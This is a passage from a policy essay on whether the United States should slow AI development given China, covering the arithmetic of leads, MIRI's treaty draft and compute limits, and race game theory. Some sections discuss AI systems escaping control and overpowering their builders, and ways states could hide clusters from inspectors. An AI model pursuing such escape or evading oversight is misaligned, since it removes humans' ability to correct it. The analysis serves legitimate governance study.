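Each month of lead allows more delay if the follower slows too. If the follower works at a fraction g of full speed, where g is still larger than f, the gap closes after L/(g − f) months and the delay becomes L(1 − f)/(g − f). For example, if the American companies work at half speed and the Chinese ones at three-quarters, a six-month lead lasts two years and allows twelve months of delay. If China slows as much as the United States does, the gap never closes, so the lead doesn't limit the delay.

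| Lead (months) | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap closes after (months) | Delay gained (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 48 | 24 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 24 | 12 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 1 | 48 | 24 |

Amodei hopes that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If China does not slow at all, that takes a lead of one to two years, the same range Anthropic hoped to secure by 2028. A lead of several months is not enough. A lead of one year, which is Trump's estimate, would just cover one extra year and leave the United States with no lead afterward.

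The United States can make up the difference in two ways. It can increase L, which is the purpose of the chip controls (they may also reduce g), or it can persuade China to reduce g by agreement. Doubling a six-month lead produces a twelve-month delay, and so does slowing China to three-quarter speed. Amodei wants both, but he seems to focus mostly on the first. By The New Indian Express's count, his essay spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

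On Amodei's timetable, the controls need three to five years to widen the lead, but a dangerous swarm could appear within a year, so much of the extra lead may come too late to help with that danger. Amodei also writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time without sacrificing the American lead. This is true if China slows down as well, or if the controls delay China by as many months as pacing delays the United States. Coordination among American companies alone would shorten the lead month by month.

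Some writers doubt that the limit matters much in practice. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that pacing need not endanger Western dominance because China is too far behind. *America First*, a post on Substack, asks whether the United States could pace itself without any agreement, since it needs an agreement only if China would otherwise overtake it. In the arithmetic, this means either that L is large or that China is already moving no faster than a slowed-down America would. Either might be true, and both are questions of fact.

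The arithmetic assumes that each side moves at a steady speed, which would not hold under recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up research, a leader that holds back gives up some of that acceleration, and a follower that does not could close the gap sooner than the formula predicts. Distillation has the opposite effect, because part of China's speed depends on America's and an American slowdown would therefore slow China too.

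A more basic weakness is that the rule bases the length of the delay on how far behind China is, regardless of how long the safety work takes. If researchers need five years to make these systems reliable and the lead is six months, Amodei's rule allows six months. He can accept this because he believes that careful companies can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The optimism matters because, for someone who expects the safety work to take decades, slowing down within the lead is hardly different from racing.

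### Slowing down together

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, employees of the leading AI companies released an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison, it was published on 28 July with 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and his successor, Jakub Pachocki. The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), it also says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

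The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses their request but points out that it concerns preparations for later coordination. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the reasoning as a claim that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Amodei went further in September, arguing that one country, or one group of allies, can slow down alone for a while. He could believe this and still sign the letter, because the lead runs out and any longer delay would need the tools the letter asks for.

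Fortune also reports that Washington had already delayed some products. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. These measures kept finished models from customers, but pacing would have to apply to the training of new ones, which is much harder for officials to observe.

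Competing companies face the same problem as competing countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer slowing down together to all racing.

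Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that a revised policy had dropped that pledge for cases in which the company has no significant lead over a competitor. Amodei's limit for countries rests on the same reasoning. A company that stops when its rivals are level with it delays only its own models, and it may leave the frontier to less careful developers. But under such a rule, companies that are level or behind never pause, and the one in front pauses only briefly. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, though this is his account of his own company.

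Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of the next and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it slows down alone, it has one month before an American competitor passes it, but if all the American companies slow down together, they have six months before the Chinese company does. This is the practical reason for Amodei's second step, and it is a good one even for people who expect no cooperation from Beijing, because an agreement among American companies would let them use a lead over China that domestic competition now prevents them from using.

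### Asking China to stay second

The plan gives China little reason to join. If both countries slow in proportion, the United States stays ahead, and Amodei wants to tighten the chip controls during the talks. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that joining means accepting permanent second place. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies' worst adversaries would eventually "give up competing with democracies" in return for a share of the benefits. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that Global Times called the September essay a Cold War playbook.

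Bauschard worries about something worse than a refusal. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. In that case, a bigger American lead would make the United States less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, also accuses him of helping to create the danger he wants to avoid, because one country's defensive measures can look like aggression to another.

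Supporters of a large lead reply that the lead makes China willing to negotiate. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent said that the two countries could discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted they would be having the same discussions if China had the lead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Anthropic's May paper likewise says that the prospects for working with China on safety are best when the American advantage is large. Bessent was in a position to know, but he was also describing his own side's bargaining strength, and the talks he meant were about keeping AI models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. China can agree to that without slowing its own progress, so its willingness to discuss it is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its own speed.

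Amodei's better reply is that most of his plan does not need Chinese consent. The evaluators and the agreement among companies could go ahead even if Beijing refused everything, and a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would leave neither country further behind. The objection is strongest against a joint limit on the speed of progress. Without one, the United States could still slow down within its existing lead, but would probably not get the year or two that Amodei hopes for. According to Exame, he told CBS that the "hardest dilemma" for his proposal would arise if China and other adversaries did not follow. The chip controls make China more likely to refuse, but they also enlarge the lead that would soften the effects of a refusal.

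### Knowing how large the lead is

A government that wants to use its lead to slow down has to know how large the lead is. Suppose it believes the lead is twelve months when it is really six, and plans to develop AI at half speed for two years. China catches up after one year and is six months ahead by the end of the second.

Bauschard's criticism makes the lead even harder to measure. He asks what the lead is in, since one country may have the best model while the other has more robots or uses AI in more factories. He argues that what matters is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other, such as cyberattacks that the victim cannot detect or repair. A defender of Amodei could accept this and measure the gap in the few abilities that matter most for security. That would be more useful than a general ranking but also more difficult, because governments have the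 most reason to hide those abilities. Anthropic's May paper notes that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, so outsiders may be judging China by weaker ones.

The embedded evaluators would see only the American side of the comparison. The New Indian Express raises a similar problem with the proposed speed limit on self-improvement, which Amodei models on the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

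When a measurement is uncertain, the usual response is to keep a margin. A government that thought its lead was between six and twelve months could plan to give up three months and then reassess. Pacing also has an advantage over a pause, although both produce the same total delay. If analysts need three months to notice that China is catching up, a leader that has stopped completely loses three months of its lead before anyone reacts, while a leader at half speed loses a month and a half. But keeping a margin reduces the time available for safety work, and a cautious government with a six-month lead would have very little left.

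## The case that racing is worse than falling behind

Amodei would keep the race going at a lower speed. Other critics reject premise 4 because they think a race to superintelligence could leave a country worse off than coming second would. Some, including PauseAI, want every leading country to stop at the same time under a treaty. A few scholars go further and argue that a country may have good reason to hold back even while its rival races, since a system that escapes control also harms the country that built it.

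### A halt for everyone

PauseAI demands a treaty that includes China, and its *FAQ* gives a second answer to the question "If we Pause, what about China?" It says that China already regulates AI more strictly than almost any other country, and that a government so used to control has more reason than most to fear a technology it cannot predict. As examples of strict regulation, it cites early Chinese bans on chatbots and on training with internet data. These bans limited what companies could offer the public and which data they could use, but not how capable a model could become.

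PauseAI supports unilateral pauses as well as joint restraint. Its formal proposal (PauseAI, 2024) said that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, and named the United States, or even California by itself, as the best place to start. It conceded that nobody can expect a country to give up its advantage for long if others carry on, and called for a global agreement for that reason. Opponents who accuse the group of wanting a unilateral pause are therefore partly right, though the group does not expect such a pause to last. More recently, PauseAI has described its demand as a pause "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty", which still leaves room for one country to go first.

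The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is much shorter and mentions no country, treaty or inspector. Over 71,000 people have signed it, including Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Its brevity probably helped attract so many signatories, but the statement does not address what happens if China refuses.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, attempts a full answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues concede much to their opponents. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt would gain perhaps a couple of years if everyone else remained free to continue.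 They reject premise 4 because they expect a catastrophe whoever builds superintelligence with present methods, so they see little difference between an American victory and a Chinese one. On this view, pausing alone would be more futile than dangerous.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the fifteen articles of the draft treaty. The United States and China would run it through a council that decides unanimously, so either could veto any change. A technical body would inspect computing sites, update the limits as the technology changed and authorise some specialised work, such as in medicine. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would deprive the world of useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also admit that neither government is willing to sign now, so they propose starting with easy steps, such as a joint promise not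 to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two countries would then tell each other about major training runs in advance, and negotiate binding limits later.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach human-level AI first. A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. Corin Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, which studies AI risk, and Gideon Futerman at Oxford.

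One argument against racing draws further conclusions from two assumptions made by people who want to race. It does not address whether superintelligence is near. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over all others. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. For the advantage to be decisive, AI must improve very suddenly, because a rival could keep up with gradual progress or interfere in time. The finished system must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.

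If both assumptions are true, the first danger is war, as Bauschard also warned. Beijing might attack data centres or chip factories before America had a system that could disarm China's nuclear forces, using cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hoping that the fighting stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the race in which players who fell behind regularly started a direct military conflict, though such games show what players find plausible, which may not be what governments would do. China would be less tempted to attack if it could steal the research, but then America would not gain a lead by racing.

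Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not try to stop an American superintelligence project. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but they say America would then have no reason to race. America might keep the project secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers would reveal it, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Finally, China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would happen only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety.

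Their reply to the first of these is too quick. Aschenbrenner wants America to race because he expects China to join later, and it can be sensible to start before a rival does. It is also doubtful that China would attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree with most of the argument but say that leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a country fighting a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think a government might still take the risk, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

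Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, war is less likely, but there is also less to gain from winning the race. A country cannot avoid the danger of war by holding back alone. If the United States stopped and China carried on, the American government would be the one deciding whether to bomb its rival's data centres.

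The second danger is loss of control. A system that can defeat every army in the world can defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman also think loss of control is more likely if AI can provide a decisive advantage, because that would require AI to improve extremely fast, perhaps by doing its own research. Methods that controlled one system might then fail on a far more capable one before anybody had developed new ones. A race makes this worse by moving people and money from work on control to work on capabilities.

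It is hard to dispute how bad such an accident would be. The claim about its likelihood is only comparative. A risk can double and still be small, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how large this one is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though an AI that seeks power might not get it. They also quote a review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk to humanity's existence was large or that there was none.

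The third danger, which Aschenbrenner also acknowledges, is that the few people in charge of a system that America did control could use it to seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman think the system would therefore have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. That takes years of work in law and philosophy as well as engineering, and a hurried, secret project is poorly suited to it. This danger is the weakest of the three reasons to accept second place. It makes winning less attractive, but losing would be no better, since a Chinese victory would concentrate power just as much.

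### Could someone win safely?

None of this proves that a race must end badly. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the three dangers. Its chance of getting past all of them is about 51 per cent, and a supporter of racing might prefer those odds to certain subordination.

Aschenbrenner hopes to improve the odds with a lead long enough that the United States can use part of it for safety work. But by Katzke and Futerman's argument about war, a lead that long may provoke China to attack, while one short enough to reassure China would leave no time for safety work. This objection assumes that China can judge how far behind it is. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes a lot about what happens after the United States wins. The US government would have to frighten China's leaders into accepting safety rules or overthrow them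 without intolerable losses. It would also have to want such rules, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. These are good reasons to think a safe victory less likely than Aschenbrenner suggests, but they do not rule it out.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that each country would restrain itself if the other did, and would race if the other raced. They do not argue that America should stop regardless of what China does. In one of their examples, building a superintelligence is the rational choice. America is about to complete one and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, after which China would either lose control or dominate. A government that regards domination as no better than extinction will go ahead, because that carries the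 lower risk.

The answer changes if extinction is worse than domination. Suppose extinction is three times as bad, and that a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. If domination counts as a loss of 1, building has an expected loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Holding back has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.24, so restraint is better even though China has promised nothing. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this view when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The model by Roussel and colleagues also allows for restraint of this kind, even against a rival that races.

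However, the calculation depends on China being unlikely to build the system. If China were certain to build one that was just as likely to escape, American restraint would only add the risk of domination, however bad extinction would be. People who favour one-sided restraint therefore need a reason to think China might not go ahead, would be more careful, or would slow down if America did.

Rendall and colleagues offer such a reason. Like Lohn, they doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, and they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with China, because joint research would make it more likely that whoever finishes first knows how to control the result. This is a mild kind of restraint that would cost America little if China ignored it. It gives much less support to a long American halt.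 (Leonard Dung is an author of both this paper and the one by Roussel and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.)

### Would a rival cheat?

A treaty would avoid this problem by stopping both programmes, but only if both sides obeyed it, and opponents such as AEI and Aschenbrenner expect cheating. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state that fears losing control of superintelligence has no reason to build it secretly unless it suspects that the other side is already doing so. Inspections only have to keep that suspicion low. They can be far from perfect, because the worse a race looks compared with joint restraint, the more doubt each government can tolerate. Katzke and Futerman even suggest that two governments that knew each other to be rational might need little inspection after the first years.

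But this holds only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that trusted its engineers to control the system would see a secret project as a way to win everything, and it could easily pretend to be afraid during negotiations. Inspectors can count chips but cannot check what a leader believes, and his successor may disagree. Some states have cheated on past treaties, so an agreement would have to rely more on inspections than Katzke and Futerman suppose.

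Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection good enough to catch cheating may also reveal military secrets. The problem is smaller when forbidden work looks different from permitted work and takes place somewhere else. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general doesn't meet these conditions, because offices and armies use the same models. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out by its size, and that governments could keep it away from the computers their armed forces use. MIRI's Aaron Scher is less optimistic, acknowledging in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

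### What inspectors could count

Scher and colleagues begin with hardware, which is much easier to find than software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would monitor the factories and follow each new chip to its buyer. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption, spies and informants.

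Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a monitored site. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites and other intelligence tools to spot the construction of very large data centres. Outside observers cannot distinguish training from ordinary use, so the draft also gives inspectors physical access. Running existing models would remain legal.

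The draft limits each training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations used in training | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report, approval and monitoring; further training of an existing model banned above 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are low. MIRI notes that about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, and DeepSeek's R1 used roughly 4 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep selling such models but not train new ones of the same size. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would set a looser limit of 10²⁵, roughly the level of GPT-4.

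Research is harder to inspect than hardware. Scher and colleagues would ban work on more powerful or more efficient training methods, and enforce the ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But whistleblowing would probably work much better in the United States than in China. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines a similar treaty plan by the group ControlAI and concludes that the plan would probably struggle in China because it misjudges how a one-party state works. A treaty could not remove the risk to a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to an international body.

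### What inspectors could miss

Small clusters are harmless for now. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 16 of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. But according to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in less than two months.

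Sudden advances would be more dangerous than gradual ones because they give little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. For this reason, they reluctantly propose restricting research. Without a restriction, inspectors would have to check ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Rendall and colleagues think algorithmic progress will probably make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware in the long run anyway. Katzke and Futerman mention this weakness in a footnote, along with the possibility that laboratories will learn to train one model across many separate sites, which would leave no giant data centre to find.

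A government might also hide a large site. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that big secret facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they saw what superintelligence could do. They could use chips bought before the treaty. Even if a site held only a tiny fraction of the world's supply, it would not be much safer, because the danger depends on the number of chips at the site. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding some chips.

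Finally, a country could break the treaty openly. The draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, and the other members could use that time to make sure the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A government that ignored the notice period would still have its chips. The draft allows sanctions against such a government and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the site of the violation. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of conflict might be enough to prevent a violation. If it were not, the treaty would lead to the same kind of attack they cite as a reason not to race.

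In November 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out at once. They were relying mostly on existing methods, such as monitoring factories, tracking purchases and sending inspectors into buildings. Less intrusive methods need more work. Remote attestation, which lets an inspector verify from a distance what a chip has been doing, is at an early stage, and an owner could defeat it by refusing to update the chip's software. The treaty's members would still have to develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips. MIRI also wants the two countries to test inspection methods together before relying on them.

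These judgements come from people who want the treaty. Katzke and Futerman do not provide independent support, since their confidence in inspections rests partly on an earlier report by Scher and a colleague at MIRI. These judgements may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would need to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would take more invasive measures. Ten months later, Amodei wrote that AI was already doing a growing share of that work.

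### What they would have to show

Supporters of a joint halt can accept the first three premises for a lone pause, as MIRI more or less does, because their case does not require America to stop safely alone or China to follow its example for nothing in return. They must still show that China would sign, and that inspectors would discover a violation early enough for other governments to stop it. How early depends on the technology. Inspections every six months might be enough against a cheat who needed four years to train a dangerous model, but not against one who needed two months.

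Supporters of one-sided restraint have the harder task of showing that American restraint would reduce the total danger rather than let another developer create the same danger. They do not need to show that a catastrophe is likely or that life under Chinese dominance would be tolerable.

Katzke and Futerman's own argument depends on less than this, because it is aimed only at people who believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Those people must accept that the superintelligence they want to build first could start a war or destroy its owner. The argument does not apply to someone who opposes a testing law because American companies would lose customers. But that person cannot also claim that losing the race would be a disaster bad enough to justify risking another.

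## Which game the argument assumes

Katzke and Futerman think that each country would hold back from superintelligence if the other did. Opponents of unilateral limits usually assume instead that China would race whatever the United States did, and conclude that the United States should race too. In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this amounts to treating racing as a *dominant strategy*, a player's best move whatever the other player does. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a blog post from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, where Roussel works, accepts that many contests over arms and technology have this form, but objects that the argument hides an assumption about how bad it would be to lose control of AI. Writing down the payoffs makes that assumption explicit.

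### Four payoffs, four games

In the simplest version, two countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or restrain. Game theorists label the possible payoffs with four letters:

- T (temptation) is what a country gets if it races alone.
- R (reward) is what each country gets if both restrain.
- P (punishment) is what each country gets if both race.
- S (the sucker's payoff) is what a country gets if it restrains alone.

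A country that expects its rival to show restraint should compare its payoff from racing alone (T) with its payoff from mutual restraint (R). If it expects its rival to race, it should compare its payoff when both race (P) with its payoff from restraining alone (S). Each comparison can go either way, which gives four possible games.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Better reply to restraint | Better reply to racing |
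|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Restrain | Race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Restrain | Restrain |

In all four games, both countries prefer joint restraint to a joint race. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, so each wants to do whatever the other does. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. In harmony, each country does best by choosing restraint, whatever the other does.

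Premise 2 of the argument about China is that China would race if the United States held back, which requires T to be larger than R for China. The advice to race anyway requires P to be larger than S for the United States. If the two countries have similar payoffs, only the prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. In a stag hunt, the United States should race if China races, but China would not race if it could see that the United States had stopped. In chicken, China would take advantage of American restraint, but the United States would do worse by racing back than by holding back.

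A description in words rarely settles which game two parties are playing. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model match 604 risks involving several parties to six standard games. The average risk fitted three games, though that figure is probably too high because they told the model to be inclusive. But when they wrote scenarios that spelled out what each side stood to gain and lose, two people working separately chose the same game for 26 of 30 scenarios.

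### An example with numbers

The following numbers are invented. Winning the race is worth 1 to a country and losing it 0, while joint restraint is worth 0.5 to each. A catastrophe costs both countries C, whoever causes it. The chance of one is 10 per cent if one country races and 15 per cent if both do. Without a catastrophe, a country that races alone wins, and two countries that both race have equal chances. The payoffs are then:

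- T = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × C = 0.9 − 0.1C
- R = 0.5
- P = 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × C = 0.425 − 0.15C
- S = 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × C = −0.1C

T is larger than R if C is below 4, and P is larger than S if C is below 8.5. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 4 and a stag hunt when it is between 4 and 8.5. When C is above 8.5, restraint is dominant. The tables show one case of each, with the American payoff first.

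| C = 2 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.2, 0.7 |
| US races | 0.7, −0.2 | 0.125, 0.125 |

| C = 6 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.6, 0.3 |
| US races | 0.3, −0.6 | −0.475, −0.475 |

| C = 10 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −0.1 |
| US races | −0.1, −1 | −1.075, −1.075 |

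When C is 2, racing raises the American payoff from 0.5 to 0.7 if China restrains and from −0.2 to 0.125 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 0.125 each, although joint restraint would have given them 0.5 each. When C is 6, the United States still does better to race if China races, but neither country gains by breaking joint restraint first. When C is 10, the United States does slightly better to restrain even if China races.

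Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller will get different boundaries from the same formulas. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe when one country races and 1.5 per cent when both do, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until C reaches 49, and restraint becomes dominant only at 98.5. Someone who also thinks a pause would do the world great harm may not be describing a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that C is zero and that lost medicine and growth reduce the value of joint restraint to 0.3. Each country then prefers a joint race, worth 0.425, to joint restraint. Game theorists call this *deadlock*, and in it even a treaty that both sides were certain to obey would make both worse off. Andreessen's position is close to this, and it depends little on China's behaviour because he would oppose most limits even if China adopted them.

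Fear of a Chinese victory is a good reason not to stop alone, but it does little to justify rejecting a joint limit. Suppose that defeat by China counts as −1 instead of 0. Restraint then becomes dominant only when C passes 18, so stopping alone is much harder to justify. The boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt stays at 4, because a country deciding whether to break joint restraint compares T with R, and it doesn't lose the race in either case. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online forum post of August 2026, makes the same point with a similar model.

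The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who opposes a pause and thinks an agreement could hold only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50 per cent. In the post's model, where joint restraint leaves everything as it is, Ash's figure is right if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance is enough to make the game a stag hunt.

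### The risk that one's own racing adds

The difference between P and S in the example is 0.425 − 0.05C. The 0.05 is the increase in the chance of catastrophe, from 10 to 15 per cent, when a country races against a rival that is already racing. The country cannot remove the 10 per cent by stopping, so the risk that matters to its decision is the 5 points that its own racing adds.

The total risk can therefore be a poor guide to whether to race. Suppose one official thinks that China's programme carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe and that American racing would raise it to 41 per cent. Another thinks racing would raise the chance from 1 per cent to 6. The first official is far more frightened, but if China races, that official should race too unless C is above 29.5, while the second should stop once C passes 9.4.

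If a second racer adds no risk, P is always 0.45 larger than S in the example, and racing is the better reply to racing however large C is. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases a pessimistic argument on this case, studying a race that has already begun and in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The loss from catastrophe is then part of a country's payoff whether it waits or deploys, so it cancels out of the decision. Tan concludes that a worse disaster deters neither side, and that both will deploy systems whose expected value is negative.

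The algebra is correct only if a country faces the same chance of disaster whatever it does. The popular version of the argument often leaves out this condition. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares that risk while only the winner gets the prize. But in the example above, both countries share the catastrophe equally and it still does not cancel, because its probability is 10 per cent with one racer and 15 per cent with two.

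Several other models make the same assumption. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives both countries a fixed penalty if either accelerates. Racing is therefore the best response to racing in every game it analyses, and the report lists the fixed penalty among its model's limitations. The forum post assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Its author later commented that if the loser's system could also cause one, restraint could become the dominant strategy across the upper part of the risk range. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

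Nobody has measured how much danger a second racer adds. It might add some because its own system could escape, or because each side skips tests when it thinks the other is close behind. American progress that China copies would also speed up the Chinese programme. But if the first superintelligence prevents anyone from building another, the loser's mistakes would not matter.

The added risk could be negative. If China racing alone carried a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a more careful American competitor reduced the total to 15 per cent by sometimes winning, then a larger C would make racing more attractive. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about such risks, wrote in Time in 2023 about people standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them decides to run because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob. He may be right about Bob, but he also has to consider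 whether his running will make Bob run. An American who defends racing this way needs evidence that American developers are more careful, and that competing with Chinese developers does not make them less careful.

The example becomes a game of chicken only if a second racer more than doubles the danger. If two racers produced a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and C were 3, T would be 0.6, R 0.5, S −0.3 and P −0.55. The danger could rise that much if the rivalry itself, through haste or a military crisis, were more dangerous than either programme. S would then exceed P, so the certainty that China would race would be a reason for the United States to hold back.

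### Playing more than once

All these calculations assume that each country chooses only once, does not see the other's choice, knows the other's payoffs, and cannot promise to restrain itself on condition that the other does. The one-sentence version of the argument about China leaves out the possibility that any of these four assumptions is false. Aschenbrenner discusses whether a treaty could survive cheating, but most people who repeat his conclusion do not.

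Suppose the two countries were contesting something smaller, such as each year's limit on training runs, and faced the payoffs in the C = 2 table every year. Each could follow a rule that game theorists call a *grim trigger*, which is to restrain itself until the other races and then race every year after that. A country that cheats gains 0.2 in the first year and loses 0.375 in every later year, so restraint is the better policy if the chance of another year of play is always above about 35 per cent. This is an instance of the *folk theorem*, a general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation if the game has no known end. If both countries know which year is the last, they will race in it, so they have no reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier year.

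Supporters of racing can reply that the race to superintelligence is played only once. After one country gains a decisive advantage, its rival can no longer punish it in a later round. Ash contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which a country can build and never use. If building superintelligence is the same act as using it, a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Abraham and colleagues accept that reaching superintelligence changes the game, and their repeated version ends as soon as one country succeeds. Joint restraint can still last if success is unlikely in any one round, but both countries must also be better off in the meantime restraining together than racing together, which is a hard condition to meet when better models bring in money.

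The reply is right about what happens after one side wins. Before then, a rival may still have time to react, since even a secret programme needs chips, buildings and months of training. Suppose a cheat needs twelve months to win. If the other side finds out after three months and takes one more to restart its own work, it has eight months to compete, and the cheat gets something closer to P than to T. If the other side finds out in the eleventh month, the cheat gets T.

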